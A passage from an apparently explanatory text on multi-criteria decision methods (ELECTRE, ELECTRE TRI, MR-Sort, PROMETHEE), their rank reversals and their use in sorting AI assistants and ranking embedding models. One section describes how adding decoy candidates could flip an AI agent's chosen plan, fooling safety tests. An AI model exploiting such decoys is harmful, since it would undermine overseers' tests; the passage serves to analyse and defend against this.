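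Their other worked example comes from eastern Switzerland, where planners compared 11 waste incineration strategies on 11 criteria. It uses ELECTRE III, which gives each outranking claim a credibility between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. For each criterion, the analyst sets the largest difference to ignore and the smallest to count in full. The downward ranking pass put strategy A9 above A7 and the upward pass put A7 above A9, so the two shared the top of the final ranking as incomparable. The researchers then made another strategy, A1, worse on two criteria. Both passes now put A7 above A9, and A7 alone came first.

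Wang and Triantaphyllou identify another way that ELECTRE II's comparison of two sites depends on the other sites, through the divisor $\delta$. Replacing A3 did not change $\delta$, but dropping A5 would reduce it from 4 to 3, the largest difference among the remaining four sites. A4's one-point lead over A1 on C3 would then count as 0.33 instead of 0.25, and A1 would no longer outrank A4, although neither site had changed. Dividing by the length of the scale, as Roy did in 1968, would easily fix this problem, but not the dependence in the two passes.

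### How often rankings fail

A rank reversal is a change in the order of two alternatives caused by adding, removing or altering a third. Wang and Triantaphyllou tested for it and for two related irregularities:

- Replacement: if a losing alternative gets worse, the top of the ranking should not change.
- Transitivity: if the method ranks the alternatives two at a time, the results should not contradict each other.
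- Agreement: if those results are consistent, together they should give the same ranking as the full problem.

They ran the tests on random problems with between 3 and 21 alternatives. For ELECTRE II they used 3 to 31 criteria, which gave 150 combinations of number of alternatives and number of criteria, and for ELECTRE III they used 3 to 61, which gave 300. They generated 10,000 problems for each combination, except in the agreement test.

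They chart the failure rates for the replacement test on scales that end at 20% for ELECTRE II and 25% for ELECTRE III. The rates usually rose with the number of alternatives. As the number of criteria grew, they rose and then fell. The transitivity test produced far more failures. For some numbers of criteria, almost no random problem with seven or nine alternatives passed. The researchers ran the agreement test only on problems with three, five or seven alternatives because they could not find enough larger ones that qualified. Failing one test didn't make a problem noticeably more likely to fail another.

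The replacement rates probably understate how many problems have this weakness, because the program tried only one random replacement per problem and a different one might have changed the winner. However, random scores may not resemble real ones, and the test counts a new tie as a failure.

Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024), in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal, tie making*, call a change from a strict order to a tie "tie making" and the opposite change "tie breaking". They reserve "rank reversal" for alternatives that swap places. By these definitions the Galway result is tie making, which is milder than a swap but still matters to a council that thought it had a clear winner.

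Wang and Triantaphyllou also tested ten published case studies, including the Irish and Swiss ones. The others included choices of a business location, a power plant and an alternative fuel for transport. Six of the ten failed the replacement test. In some, the winner gained or lost a joint winner, and in others a different alternative won. Nine failed the transitivity test, and the one that passed failed the agreement test. For two of the cases, the original publications didn't give the thresholds, so the researchers set their own. At least one of their written examples doesn't match their table of results. The winner changes from A4 to A10 and A18, but the table lists only five alternatives for that case.

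The Galway data fail the transitivity test. When the method compares two alternatives at a time, A2 ties with A5 and A5 ties with A3, but A2 beats A3. A consistent ranking cannot contain all three results.

Wang and Triantaphyllou say that irregularities tend to occur when alternatives are very close to each other. Dejaegere and De Smet (2022), in *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences*, cite a similar finding for PROMETHEE, another outranking method, where only alternatives with similar total scores can swap ranks. But "close" describes A2 and A5 poorly. Their strengths are so different that comparing them directly can't determine their order, so it depends on the other sites.

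### A fragile comparison

In *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities..."* (2009), Figueira and Roy accepted that the tests showed some limitations of ELECTRE II and III but interpreted the results differently, a position Figueira and colleagues restated in their 2010 survey. They don't think there is a true ranking for the method to discover. If the order of two alternatives depends on a third, they conclude that the comparison between the two is not robust.

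Wang and Triantaphyllou believed they were the first to report reversals in ELECTRE. According to the survey, Roy had already shown in 1973 that reversals could occur, and had argued that it was often unrealistic to require the ranking of two options not to depend on the others. Some dependence is hard to avoid in methods that rank options by pairwise majorities, for reasons related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The survey adds that a stable result may not mean much, since a weighted sum can give the same answer every time because it treats arbitrary numbers as real measurements.

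The survey's answer on transitivity is convincing. Majorities can form cycles, as they did with the three products in the previous section, and the survey cites Gehrlein's calculation that the chance of a cycle is 50% with 25 voters and 11 candidates. A method that counts criteria as votes will therefore often fail the transitivity test, but this is a defect only if there is a separate reason to require transitivity.

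The answer on reversals is half right. In Galway, the comparison of A2 with A5 was fragile, and the pairwise results never supported putting either first, so A2's first place was unjustified even before A3 was made worse. But the method still gave a complete ranking with A2 alone at the top, and readers could not tell from that ranking that A2 and second-placed A5 were incomparable. Someone had to alter A3 to find out. Analysts usually check a result by varying the weights and thresholds, but if they keep the same list of alternatives, they may never see how much the result depends on that list.

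Figueira and colleagues also note that reversals can occur only when the set of alternatives changes, and that many real decisions involve a small, known set. In Galway, however, the set did change. The Irish Times' *Councillors vote in favour of Mutton Island site* reports that Howlin offered to pay for an underground plant on the island without a causeway, which the council's consulting engineers called unacceptable. Councillors voted 11 to 2 against seeking tenders for such alternatives. Under ELECTRE II, adding even a design that was certain to lose could have changed the order of the others.

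The reply also does little to address manipulation, a danger Wang and Triantaphyllou mention. Suppose the council's list contains only A1, A2, A4 and A5, so that A2 and A5 tie for first place. An official who favours A5 proposes a sixth site, A6, identical to A5 except that it scores 2 instead of 3 on C3. Nobody would choose A6, because A5 dominates it. But A5 strongly outranks A6 and A2 does not, so A5 now stays one round longer in the upward pass and ranks first alone. An official who favours A2 can get the opposite result by proposing A3 instead. If A3 and A6 are both on the list, A2 and A5 tie again.

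| Sites added to A1, A2, A4 and A5 | First place |
|---|---|
| None | A2 and A5 |
| A3 | A2 |
| A6 | A5 |
| A3 and A6 | A2 and A5 |

A2 and A5 swap places depending on which losing site is on the list. A weighted sum with the same weights would give A2 3.86 and A5 3.51 whichever other sites were on the list, provided the analyst didn't rescale the scores to fit the list. Wang and Triantaphyllou report that a version of the analytic hierarchy process that multiplies scores instead of adding them also avoids such reversals. Like the weighted sum, it puts A2 first, but it puts A3 second and A5 third. Both methods allow compensation, so an analyst who wants vetoes would have to add them separately. Wang and Triantaphyllou suggest looking for a new method that combines qualities of ELECTRE and the multiplicative method without the reversals.

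### When a bad candidate changes what an AI system does

A planning authority can treat a reversal as a reason to look at two sites again, but an AI system that acts on the ranking immediately may not have that chance. Suppose an agent drafts several plans for a task, ranks them with ELECTRE II and carries out the top-ranked one. Adding a slightly worse version of one of those plans could change which plan it carries out.

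This matters little if the plans that change places are equally acceptable. But A2 scores 5 on C2 and A5 scores 1. If C2 measured safety, a plan the agent would never carry out could determine whether it chose the safest plan available or the least safe.

The danger is greater if other people can add candidates. When a shopping agent compares products, for example, a seller could list an inferior copy of a product to help the original win. An agent that drafts its own plans could unintentionally create the same effect if it tends to produce many variations on one kind of plan. Safety tests would also be less informative, because an agent that chose well in the tests might choose differently when the same good plans appeared alongside different bad ones.

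Training would have a similar problem if developers rewarded answers by their place in such a ranking. One answer could score above another in one group and below it in a different group. GRPO also compares the answers in a group, but it adjusts all their rewards in the same way, so adding a bad answer cannot reverse the order of two others whose rewards are fixed.

A new candidate can sometimes be a good reason to choose differently among the existing ones. For example, an agent considering a plan that involves asking for more time might realize that the deadline is flexible, which could make a slower and safer plan the best choice. The agent has then learned something about the other plans and should change their scores. In the Galway test, however, nothing about A2 or A5 had changed.

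Developers could catch many of these cases by having the agent check whether its first choice directly outranks the runner-up. They could also have it repeat the ranking several times, leaving out a different losing candidate each time, which would usually take little work compared with drafting the plans. For Galway, either check would have shown that A2's lead over A5 was fragile. The agent would then have two plans and no clear winner, so it would still need to ask someone or follow a default rule, as with ELECTRE I.

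If the agent only needs to know whether a plan is good enough to carry out, it doesn't have to rank the plans. Figueira and colleagues note that ELECTRE's sorting methods assign each alternative to a class based on its own scores, so its class doesn't depend on which other alternatives are being considered.

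## Sorting options into ordered classes with ELECTRE TRI

A ranking can put a bad alternative first if the others are worse. A developer deciding whether an assistant is fit to release needs to compare it with a standard, regardless of how good other assistants are. Analysts call this sorting. They define several classes in advance, order them from worst to best, and assign each alternative to one of them.

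Moscarola and Roy's *Procédure automatique d'examen de dossiers fondée sur une segmentation trichotomique* (1977) describes an early sorting procedure, which divided schools into those that deserved more funding, those that should receive less, and a middle class of unclear cases. ELECTRE TRI, which Roy's doctoral student Wei Yu introduced in 1992, extended the idea to any number of classes. It compares each alternative only with reference profiles, which are imaginary alternatives that mark the boundaries between classes. The rank reversals seen in Galway therefore cannot occur.

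A weighted sum with cutoffs has the same advantage. UTADIS, a sorting method from 1982, adds up a value for each criterion and assigns each option to a class by its total. But a cutoff of 6.5 would release X, whose weighted sum is 6.6, even though it scores 3 on safety. The reason to choose ELECTRE TRI therefore has to be its vetoes and its limits on compensation.

Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part I* that some schools and universities already use a rule of this kind. A student passes the year with at least 10 out of 20 in all but at most two subjects, provided no mark is below 8. In ELECTRE TRI's terms, the profile is a mark of 10 in every subject, a group of subjects is large enough if it leaves out at most two, and the veto threshold is 2. A student with 7 in history therefore fails, even with 20 in mathematics.

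### Thresholds and credibility

The full method replaces these sharp limits with gradual ones. Suppose we want to test the claim that alternative $a$ is at least as good as profile $b$. Write $\Delta_j = g_j(b) - g_j(a)$ for the number of points by which $a$ falls short on criterion $j$. The indifference threshold $q_j$ is the largest shortfall that the analyst ignores, and the preference threshold $p_j$ is the point from which a shortfall counts in full. The criterion's support for the claim, its partial concordance, is

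$$c_j(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta_j \le q_j \\ \dfrac{p_j - \Delta_j}{p_j - q_j} & \text{if } q_j < \Delta_j < p_j \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta_j \ge p_j \end{cases}$$

The overall concordance is the weighted total, $c(a,b) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(a,b)$, with weights that sum to 1. Small errors in the scores therefore matter less than in ELECTRE I.

Opposition begins where support ends. With a veto threshold $t_j$, the partial discordance is

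$$d_j(a,b) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \Delta_j \le p_j \\ \dfrac{\Delta_j - p_j}{t_j - p_j} & \text{if } p_j < \Delta_j < t_j \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta_j \ge t_j \end{cases}$$

The credibility index combines the two:

$$\sigma(a,b) = c(a,b) \prod_{j:\; d_j(a,b) > c(a,b)} \frac{1 - d_j(a,b)}{1 - c(a,b)}$$

The product includes only criteria whose discordance exceeds the overall concordance. If there are none, credibility equals concordance. A shortfall that reaches the veto threshold reduces credibility to zero. $a$ outranks $b$ if $\sigma(a,b)$ is at least the cutting level $\lambda$, which analysts usually set between 0.5 and 1. ELECTRE III, the ranking method used for the Swiss waste strategies, uses the same credibility index.

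The index is hard to interpret, though. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, notes that it has a clear meaning when every criterion either fully supports the claim or doesn't support it at all, and none shows any discordance. It is then the weight of the supporting criteria. In other cases, it mixes partial support and partial opposition in a complicated way. The sloping part of the concordance function also brings back a little compensation, because half of one criterion's support can replace half of another's.

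### Two rules that can disagree

ELECTRE TRI has two ways of turning these comparisons into a class:

- The pessimistic rule starts with the highest profile and works down. It stops at the first profile that the alternative outranks and assigns the class just above that profile.
- The optimistic rule starts with the lowest profile and works up. It stops at the first profile that outranks the alternative without being outranked in return, and assigns the class just below.

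When no profile meets its condition, the pessimistic rule assigns the alternative to the lowest class, and the optimistic rule assigns it to the highest. The pessimistic rule thus places an alternative in a higher class only if there is evidence that it is good enough, while the optimistic rule does so unless there is evidence that it isn't.

Suppose the developer wants to sort the three assistants into "release", "review" and "withhold". The scores and settings in this example are invented.

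| | Helpfulness | Safety | Honesty | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower limit of "release" | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Lower limit of "review" | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| X | 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Every criterion has an indifference threshold of 0.5 and a preference threshold of 1.5, so an option that falls one point short on a criterion gets half of that criterion's weight. Only safety has a veto threshold, which is 3.5. The cutting level is 0.6.

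Y falls one point short of the release profile on helpfulness, so it gets 0.15 there instead of 0.3. Its credibility is 0.85, and it outranks the profile.

X beats the review profile on three criteria, which gives a concordance of 0.7, but is three points worse on safety. The discordance on safety is (3 − 1.5) / (3.5 − 1.5) = 0.75. Because this exceeds the concordance, the credibility falls to 0.7 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.58, just below the cutting level. Against the release profile, X is five points worse on safety, so its credibility is zero.

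| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant outranks release profile | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Assistant outranks review profile | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Release profile outranks assistant | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Review profile outranks assistant | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Pessimistic class | withhold | release | review |
| Optimistic class | release | release | review |

The rules agree on Y and Z, but one puts X in the lowest class and the other puts it in the highest. X is too unsafe to outrank either profile, but it is so far ahead on helpfulness and cost that neither profile outranks it, so it is incomparable with both. Bouyssou and Marchant (2014), in *On the relations between ELECTRE TRI-B and ELECTRE TRI-C*, explain that the two rules differ only when an alternative is incomparable with at least one profile, and that the optimistic rule then assigns the higher class.

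Most applications use only the pessimistic rule. It gives a sensible result for X, but a developer who sees only "withhold" can't tell whether the assistant is poor at everything or excellent except for one serious failing. Running both rules would distinguish these cases. Approving releases by the optimistic rule alone would be dangerous, because strengths elsewhere can prevent an unsafe assistant from being outranked. A minimum safety score, like the pass-or-fail gates in some language-model rewards, would exclude X under either rule.

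### The majority-rule version

With $n$ criteria and $m$ classes, ELECTRE TRI needs $3n + nm + 1$ numbers, even if each criterion's thresholds are the same for all profiles. The developer's four criteria and three classes require 25.

Leroy, Mousseau and Pirlot proposed MR-Sort in 2011. It drops the indifference, preference and veto thresholds, which leaves 13 parameters in this example. An alternative reaches a class if it meets the class's lower profile on criteria with enough combined weight. Otherwise MR-Sort tries the next class down, as the pessimistic rule does.

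With the weights above and a majority level of 0.6, MR-Sort would release X, because X meets the release profile on every criterion except safety, and those criteria have 0.7 of the weight. The developer can prevent this by giving safety more than 0.4 of the weight, since the other criteria then total less than 0.6. For example, weights of 0.25, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15 put X in "withhold", Y in "release" and Z in "review". But an assistant that missed the release profile on safety by even a tenth of a point could then not be released, no matter how good it was otherwise, whereas a veto threshold would have allowed such a small shortfall.

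### Learning the settings from examples

People asked directly for weights may confuse importance with exchange rates, as described earlier. Ersek Uyanık recommends asking about classes instead, for example whether the panel would release an assistant with certain scores. The answers show which groups of criteria are winning groups, meaning that an option qualifies for a class if it meets the class's profile on those criteria.

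Even so, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of criteria. Four criteria allow 168 lists of winning groups, so identifying the right one can take eight or more yes-or-no answers. Seven criteria allow about 2.4 trillion lists, which can take 42 or more. The developer would also have to find the profiles.

Alternatively, a computer can infer the settings from assistants that experts have already classified. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (2021) describes this task as finding the weights, majority level and profiles that best reproduce the experts' labels. "Non-monotone" refers to criteria on which more isn't always better. Answer length could be one, since an answer can be too short or too long.

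Belahcène and colleagues say that analysts typically have a few dozen examples. Exact optimisation can fit MR-Sort to about 100, and approximate algorithms handle larger sets. A genetic algorithm has fitted the full ELECTRE TRI to as many as 1,000 examples with up to 10 criteria. But those examples were artificial, generated by ELECTRE TRI models, so the test didn't measure how well the method matches human judgement.

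The best evidence on real data comes from a comparison on ten datasets of 120 to 1,728 objects, with 4 to 16 criteria and 2 to 36 classes. The researchers fitted each model to part of the data and used it to predict the classes of the rest. MR-Sort was competitive with UTADIS. Choquistic regression, a machine-learning method that allows criteria to interact, was often more accurate than both, but no method was best on every dataset. MR-Sort's simplicity therefore did not put it at a large disadvantage. However, a panel usually provides far fewer examples than these datasets contain, and Belahcène and colleagues know of no comparison of sorting models on small datasets.

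Many parameter settings can fit a small set of examples. Suppose the panel's only labels are "withhold" for X, "release" for Y and "review" for Z. The MR-Sort weights just given reproduce all three labels. A rule that requires every criterion to meet its profile also reproduces them if the helpfulness requirement for release is lowered from 7 to 6. But for a new assistant that scores 5 on helpfulness, 9 on safety and 8 on the other two criteria, the weighted rule gives "release" and the unanimous rule gives "review".

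An analyst can list every class that a model fitting the panel's labels would assign to an option, instead of picking one model. The analyst can also sample many such models and count how often each class appears. If a new assistant could be in either "release" or "review", the panel should label it next, since the label would rule out some of the models. The counts depend on how the analyst samples, so they aren't the probability that the assistant is safe to release.

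Labels can also contradict each other. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) turns the examples into a logic problem to test whether any model of this type reproduces them all. This method assumes that the labels are all correct. A later extension looks for the largest subset of examples that one model can reproduce. The developer still has to find out whether the discarded labels were errors or judgements that the model can't represent.

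### Which judgements the method can represent

Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, worked out exactly which judgements fit their noncompensatory sorting model. For two classes, the model divides the scores on each criterion into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. An alternative is acceptable if it is satisfactory on a winning group of criteria, and adding a criterion to a winning group always gives another winning group.

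The model is called noncompensatory because improving a score that is already satisfactory cannot change an option's class. Some compensation in the usual sense remains, because a satisfactory score on one criterion can replace a satisfactory score on another if either one would complete a winning group.

MR-Sort is the special case in which weights and a majority level determine the winning groups of criteria. Some lists of winning groups can't be produced by any weights. For example, suppose helpfulness and safety together are enough, and so are honesty and cost, but helpfulness and honesty are not, and neither are safety and cost. The two winning pairs would together have to weigh at least twice the majority level, and the two losing pairs would have to weigh less than that. But both totals include each criterion once, so they must be equal.

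A set of judgements fits the noncompensatory model if it meets two conditions:

- Linearity: suppose a panel accepts one assistant with a safety score of 6 and another with a safety score of 8. If the two assistants swap safety scores, the panel must still accept at least one of them. The same must hold for any pair of scores on any criterion.
- Two grades: the panel's judgements may distinguish at most two levels on each criterion.

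Under linearity, the panel cannot treat a score of 8 as better than a 6 in one context and worse in another. A weighted sum with a cutoff also satisfies linearity. The second condition is much more restrictive. Suppose the panel accepts a safety score of 6 from a very helpful assistant but requires 8 from a moderately helpful one, and rejects 4 in both cases. The panel is then distinguishing three levels of safety, which breaks the condition.

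A model with vetoes can still represent those judgements if the panel would reject a safety score of 4 whatever the other scores were. If the panel would accept a 4 from an assistant scoring 10 on everything else, even a model with vetoes cannot represent its judgements, because the panel is trading safety against other qualities in steps. The developer can use these conditions to check whether a noncompensatory method suits the panel before using one.

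The companion paper, *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM II* (2005), extends the analysis to more than two classes and includes the pessimistic rule as a special case, but not the optimistic rule. In Bouyssou and Marchant's counterexample, five criteria have equal weight, the profile is 10 on each, the cutting level is 0.8, and there are no vetoes or other thresholds.

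| Scores | Optimistic result |
|---|---|
| 11, 11, 9, 9, 9 | accept |
| 10, 11, 9, 9, 9 | reject |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | accept |

The optimistic rule accepts an alternative that scores 11, 11, 9, 9, 9 but rejects it if one 11 drops to 10, so 10 must be unsatisfactory on that criterion and, by symmetry, on the other four. Yet the rule accepts an alternative that scores 10 on everything. This conflict arises because 11, 11, 9, 9, 9 is incomparable with the profile, and the optimistic rule accepts incomparable alternatives.

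### Reversing the scales

Bouyssou and Marchant's 2014 paper also describes an alternative that falls below a profile on every criterion and still enters the class above it. There are nine equally weighted criteria, the profile is 50 on each, and the method ignores shortfalls of up to 6. The cutting level is 0.65 and there are no vetoes. An alternative with six scores of 45 and three of 30 outranks the profile, because the six 45s count as ties and six of nine criteria are enough to meet the cutting level. The profile also outranks the alternative, so the method treats them as equally good, and both assignment rules put the alternative in the higher class.

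That convention also means that the results can depend on the direction in which the scales and classes are ordered. The developer could score harmfulness instead of safety, reverse the other scales in the same way, and list "withhold" as the highest class, all without changing the information. Y and the release profile outrank each other, so both rules put Y in the higher of the two neighbouring classes, which is "release" in the original order and "review" after the reversal.

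The change is larger for X. With the scales reversed, the pessimistic rule puts X in "release", because the test is now whether X is bad enough to withhold, rather than whether it is safe enough. Whether the rule is cautious therefore depends on the direction in which the developer has ordered the classes. Roy later suggested calling the rules "pseudo-conjunctive" and "pseudo-disjunctive" instead, partly because the scales might measure something like riskiness.

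Bouyssou and Marchant propose applying the pessimistic rule in both directions and reporting both answers. Z would then be in "review", Y anywhere from "review" to "release", and X anywhere from "withhold" to "release". These results don't depend on the direction of the scales, but they leave more decisions to the developer.

Another variant, ELECTRE TRI-C, describes each class by a typical member instead of its lower boundary. People may find typical members easier to describe. However, Bouyssou and Marchant show that each method can produce classifications that the other cannot, even if an analyst moves the profiles, so the choice of method can affect the results.

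### What the developer still has to choose

The sorting depends most on the profiles, but Roy and Bouyssou acknowledged in their 1993 textbook that an analyst can rarely deduce exactly where to place them from a general idea of the classes. In the example, lowering the safety score of the review profile from 6 to 5.9 raises X's credibility from 0.58 to 0.70, and the pessimistic rule moves X from "withhold" to "review". A developer who sets the profiles after seeing the scores could therefore choose the result. Other alternatives have no influence on the sorting only if the profiles are fixed beforehand. Any settings learned from examples must also be fixed beforehand, since a new example can change them.

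Raising the cutting level never moves an option to a higher class under the pessimistic rule, but it can under the optimistic rule. At 0.6, the optimistic rule assigns Y to "release". At 0.88, Y no longer outranks the release profile, which still outranks Y, so Y drops to "review". At 0.95, neither outranks the other, so Y returns to "release".

Finally, the developer has to decide whether the classes form an order. ELECTRE TRI treats "review" as a level of quality between the other two, which suits Z, an assistant with moderate scores throughout. X, however, might need a review because its strengths and weaknesses conflict. The developer could instead use only "release" and "withhold", separated by the release profile, and send an assistant to human reviewers when the two rules disagree. Both rules would then assign Y to "release" and Z to "withhold", and X would go to the reviewers.

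## Ranking AI models with PROMETHEE II

Sorting can show a developer which models are good enough, but a product usually needs just one. For example, a company building a search engine has to pick one embedding model from the many available to download. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search engine can find documents that match a question even if the wording differs. Public leaderboards typically rank these models by their average score across many datasets.

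*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) tests how much the rankings of AI models depend on the method used to combine their scores across datasets. It ranks the models on MTEB, a large multilingual leaderboard, in 15 ways. Six of these use PROMETHEE II, an outranking method that goes back to work by Jean-Pierre Brans in 1982, with the models as the alternatives and the datasets as the criteria.

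### From leads to flows

ELECTRE I gives a yes or no answer to the question of whether one alternative outranks another. PROMETHEE instead measures how strongly the scores favour each of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a preference function, which converts a lead of $d$ points into a degree of preference. Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, offer six:

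| Function | Degree of preference for a lead of $d$ |
|---|---|
| Usual | 1 for any lead |
| Quasi | 0 up to $q$, then 1 |
| Linear | $d/p$ up to $p$, then 1 |
| Level | 0 up to $q$, ½ up to $p$, then 1 |
| Linear with indifference | 0 up to $q$, rising steadily to 1 at $p$ |
| Gaussian | $1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ |

As in ELECTRE TRI, $q$ is the largest lead to ignore and $p$ is the point from which a lead counts in full. The Gaussian function has no sharp corners, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it rises. An alternative that ties with or trails another on a criterion gets a preference value of 0 over it on that criterion.

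The preference index adds up these degrees $P_j$, using weights that sum to 1:

$$\pi(a,b) = \sum_j w_j\, P_j(a,b)$$

Suppose the developer keeps the three assistants' original scores and weights and uses the linear function with $p = 2$ for every criterion. X leads Y by three points on helpfulness, which counts in full and adds 0.3 to $\pi(X,Y)$. Its one-point leads on honesty and cost count half and add 0.1 each, so $\pi(X,Y) = 0.5$. Y's five-point lead on safety gives $\pi(Y,X) = 0.3$.

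With $n$ alternatives, the positive flow of $a$ is its average preference over the others, and the negative flow is their average preference over it:

$$\phi^+(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} \pi(a,b), \qquad \phi^-(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} \pi(b,a)$$

| | Over X | Over Y | Over Z | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
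| Y | 0.30 | – | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0 | – | 0.150 | 0.575 | −0.425 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one alternative above another only if its positive flow is no lower and its negative flow is no higher. X has the higher positive flow, but Y has the lower negative flow, so the method leaves them incomparable and ranks both above Z. PROMETHEE II subtracts the negative flow from the positive flow and ranks by the result, which puts X first.

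The subtraction can hide incomparability. In an example by Brans and colleagues with six hydroelectric projects, PROMETHEE II ranks project 2 second and project 1 last, but PROMETHEE I leaves the two incomparable. Project 1 would produce 90 megawatts and force eight villages to move, while project 2 would produce 58 megawatts and force one to move. Brans and colleagues argue that the partial ranking from PROMETHEE I contains "more realistic information", and they offer the complete ranking from PROMETHEE II for people who ask for it.

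However, incomparability in PROMETHEE I is a poor guide to how deep a conflict is. The second project has a much higher positive flow than the first (0.40 against 0.22) and only a slightly worse negative flow (0.38 against 0.37), so a small change in the scores could have put it clearly above the first. The flows also include comparisons with the other four projects, whereas incomparability in ELECTRE I depends only on the pair being compared.

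### No veto on safety

PROMETHEE has no veto. With the threshold of 2, Y's and Z's leads over X on safety already count in full, so X's safety score could fall from 3 to 0 without changing any number in the table, and X would still rank first.

A higher threshold makes large gaps matter more, but it also makes PROMETHEE II more like a weighted sum. Mareschal (2015) proved in *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* that PROMETHEE II and the weighted sum give the same ranking if every criterion uses the linear function with the same threshold, and that threshold is at least the largest gap between any two scores. If every criterion uses the usual function, PROMETHEE II matches the Borda method, which ranks alternatives by their weighted average rank.

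| Smallest lead that counts in full | Net flow of X | Net flow of Y | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead (usual function) | 0.40 | 0.20 | X |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.175 | X |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | X and Y |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | Y |

At a threshold of 5, gains on other criteria can make up for a loss on safety at the same rates as in a weighted sum. At a threshold of 2, a disastrous safety score lowers X's net flow no more than a poor one does. Whatever the threshold, safety can subtract at most its weight of 0.3 from a net flow, and leads on other criteria can make up for that. A grave failing therefore does not block a model, which would disappoint a developer who chose PROMETHEE expecting an outranking method to do that.

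The choice of threshold may matter less in practice than this example suggests. Brans and colleagues randomly varied the thresholds in 21 problems within a range of 20%. The new complete rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means an identical order. For ELECTRE III, the average was 0.94 to 0.95. But first place can change even when the average correlation is high, and the rankings were less stable when the criteria disagreed more.

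### Fifteen rankings of the same models

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues took their scores from MTEB on 26 December 2025. For each task, they kept only open models not trained on that task's datasets. They studied nine tasks, including classification, retrieval and bitext mining (finding sentences that are translations of each other), and analysed five languages in detail.

They combined the scores with five methods:

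- the weighted sum
- TOPSIS, which measures each model's distance from an imaginary best model and an imaginary worst one
- VIKOR, which combines a model's total shortfall with its largest shortfall on any one dataset
- PROMETHEE II with the usual function
- PROMETHEE II with the Gaussian function.

They ran each method with three sets of weights. The first weighted all datasets equally. The second, CRITIC, gives more weight to datasets on which models' scores vary widely and correlate less with their scores on the other datasets. The third, MEREC, gives more weight to datasets whose removal would most change the models' overall scores. None of the three required anyone to judge which datasets mattered most for a particular use.

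The choice of scheme often didn't change which model came first. In classification, Qwen3-Embedding-8B came first under all 15 schemes in English, French, German and Spanish. In English pair classification, where a model judges how two texts are related, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and four other large models did best overall, but PROMETHEE II with the usual function ranked them substantially lower than the other methods did. That version averages ranks, so it treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of twenty points. The five models may have ranked lower because they won easily on some datasets but fell slightly behind many close rivals on others.

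Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also compared each scheme with the leaderboard's own ranking. The rank correlations varied with the task and the language:

| Task | Language | Correlation with MTEB, by scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | French, German, Spanish | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Classification | English | 0.76 to 0.82 |
| Reranking search results | English | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Pair classification | English | 0.65 to 0.77 |
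| Judging similarity of meaning | English | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Clustering | English | 0.45 to 0.72 |

In English pair classification, the correlation with the leaderboard's ranking dropped clearly when PROMETHEE II used the usual function and MEREC weights. In French retrieval, however, the outlier was TOPSIS with CRITIC weights, and in another English task the weighted sum agreed least with the leaderboard. The leaderboard's ranking is only one way to combine the scores, so a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

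The choice of weights could change a model's rank a great deal. Under most schemes, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was among the top ten models in six of the nine English tasks, but with MEREC weights it was in only two or three. MEREC's formula divides the worst model's score on each dataset by every other model's score and takes logarithms, so one model that scores close to zero on a dataset can greatly increase that dataset's weight. So when a formula sets the weights from the scores of the models being ranked, even the weighted sum can change the order of two models because of a third.

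The best model also changed with the task. In retrieval, much smaller models such as bilingual-embedding-large did best, partly because of the rule about training data. Only llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an eight-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, was among the most consistent models across tasks in all five languages.

The study overstates how stable some rankings are. It counts a ranking as robust to the choice of scheme even when a task has only one dataset in a given language, as clustering does in German, Hindi and Spanish. With a single criterion, all of these methods rank models by their scores, so they must produce the same ranking. The study also lists bge-m3 as fully robust for French bitext mining, but reports in its detailed discussion that no model on that task combined consistently high ranks with low sensitivity to both the scheme and the choice of datasets.

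### Copies of a losing model

Suppose someone adds a fine-tuned copy of Z with the same four scores to the list. Y dominates both versions of Z, so neither could be the best choice. Yet with the threshold of 2, Y takes first place from X, with a net flow of 0.30 to X's 0.27. Y beats each version of Z by more than X does, and PROMETHEE II now counts that advantage twice. PROMETHEE I leaves X and Y incomparable before and after the copy is added.

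This is a rank reversal of the kind that Wang and Triantaphyllou found in ELECTRE. In *Some results about rank reversal instances in the PROMETHEE methods*, Verly and De Smet (2013) ran PROMETHEE I and II on artificial datasets to measure how often reversals occur, and worked out conditions that rule them out.

The formula for the flows explains the finding, cited by Dejaegere and De Smet, that only alternatives with similar flows can swap places. A third model can shift the gap between two others only through its own comparisons with them, and each of those comparisons contributes between −1 and 1 before the division by $n-1$. Adding or removing one model therefore cannot reverse two others whose net flows differ by more than

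$$\frac{2}{n-1}$$

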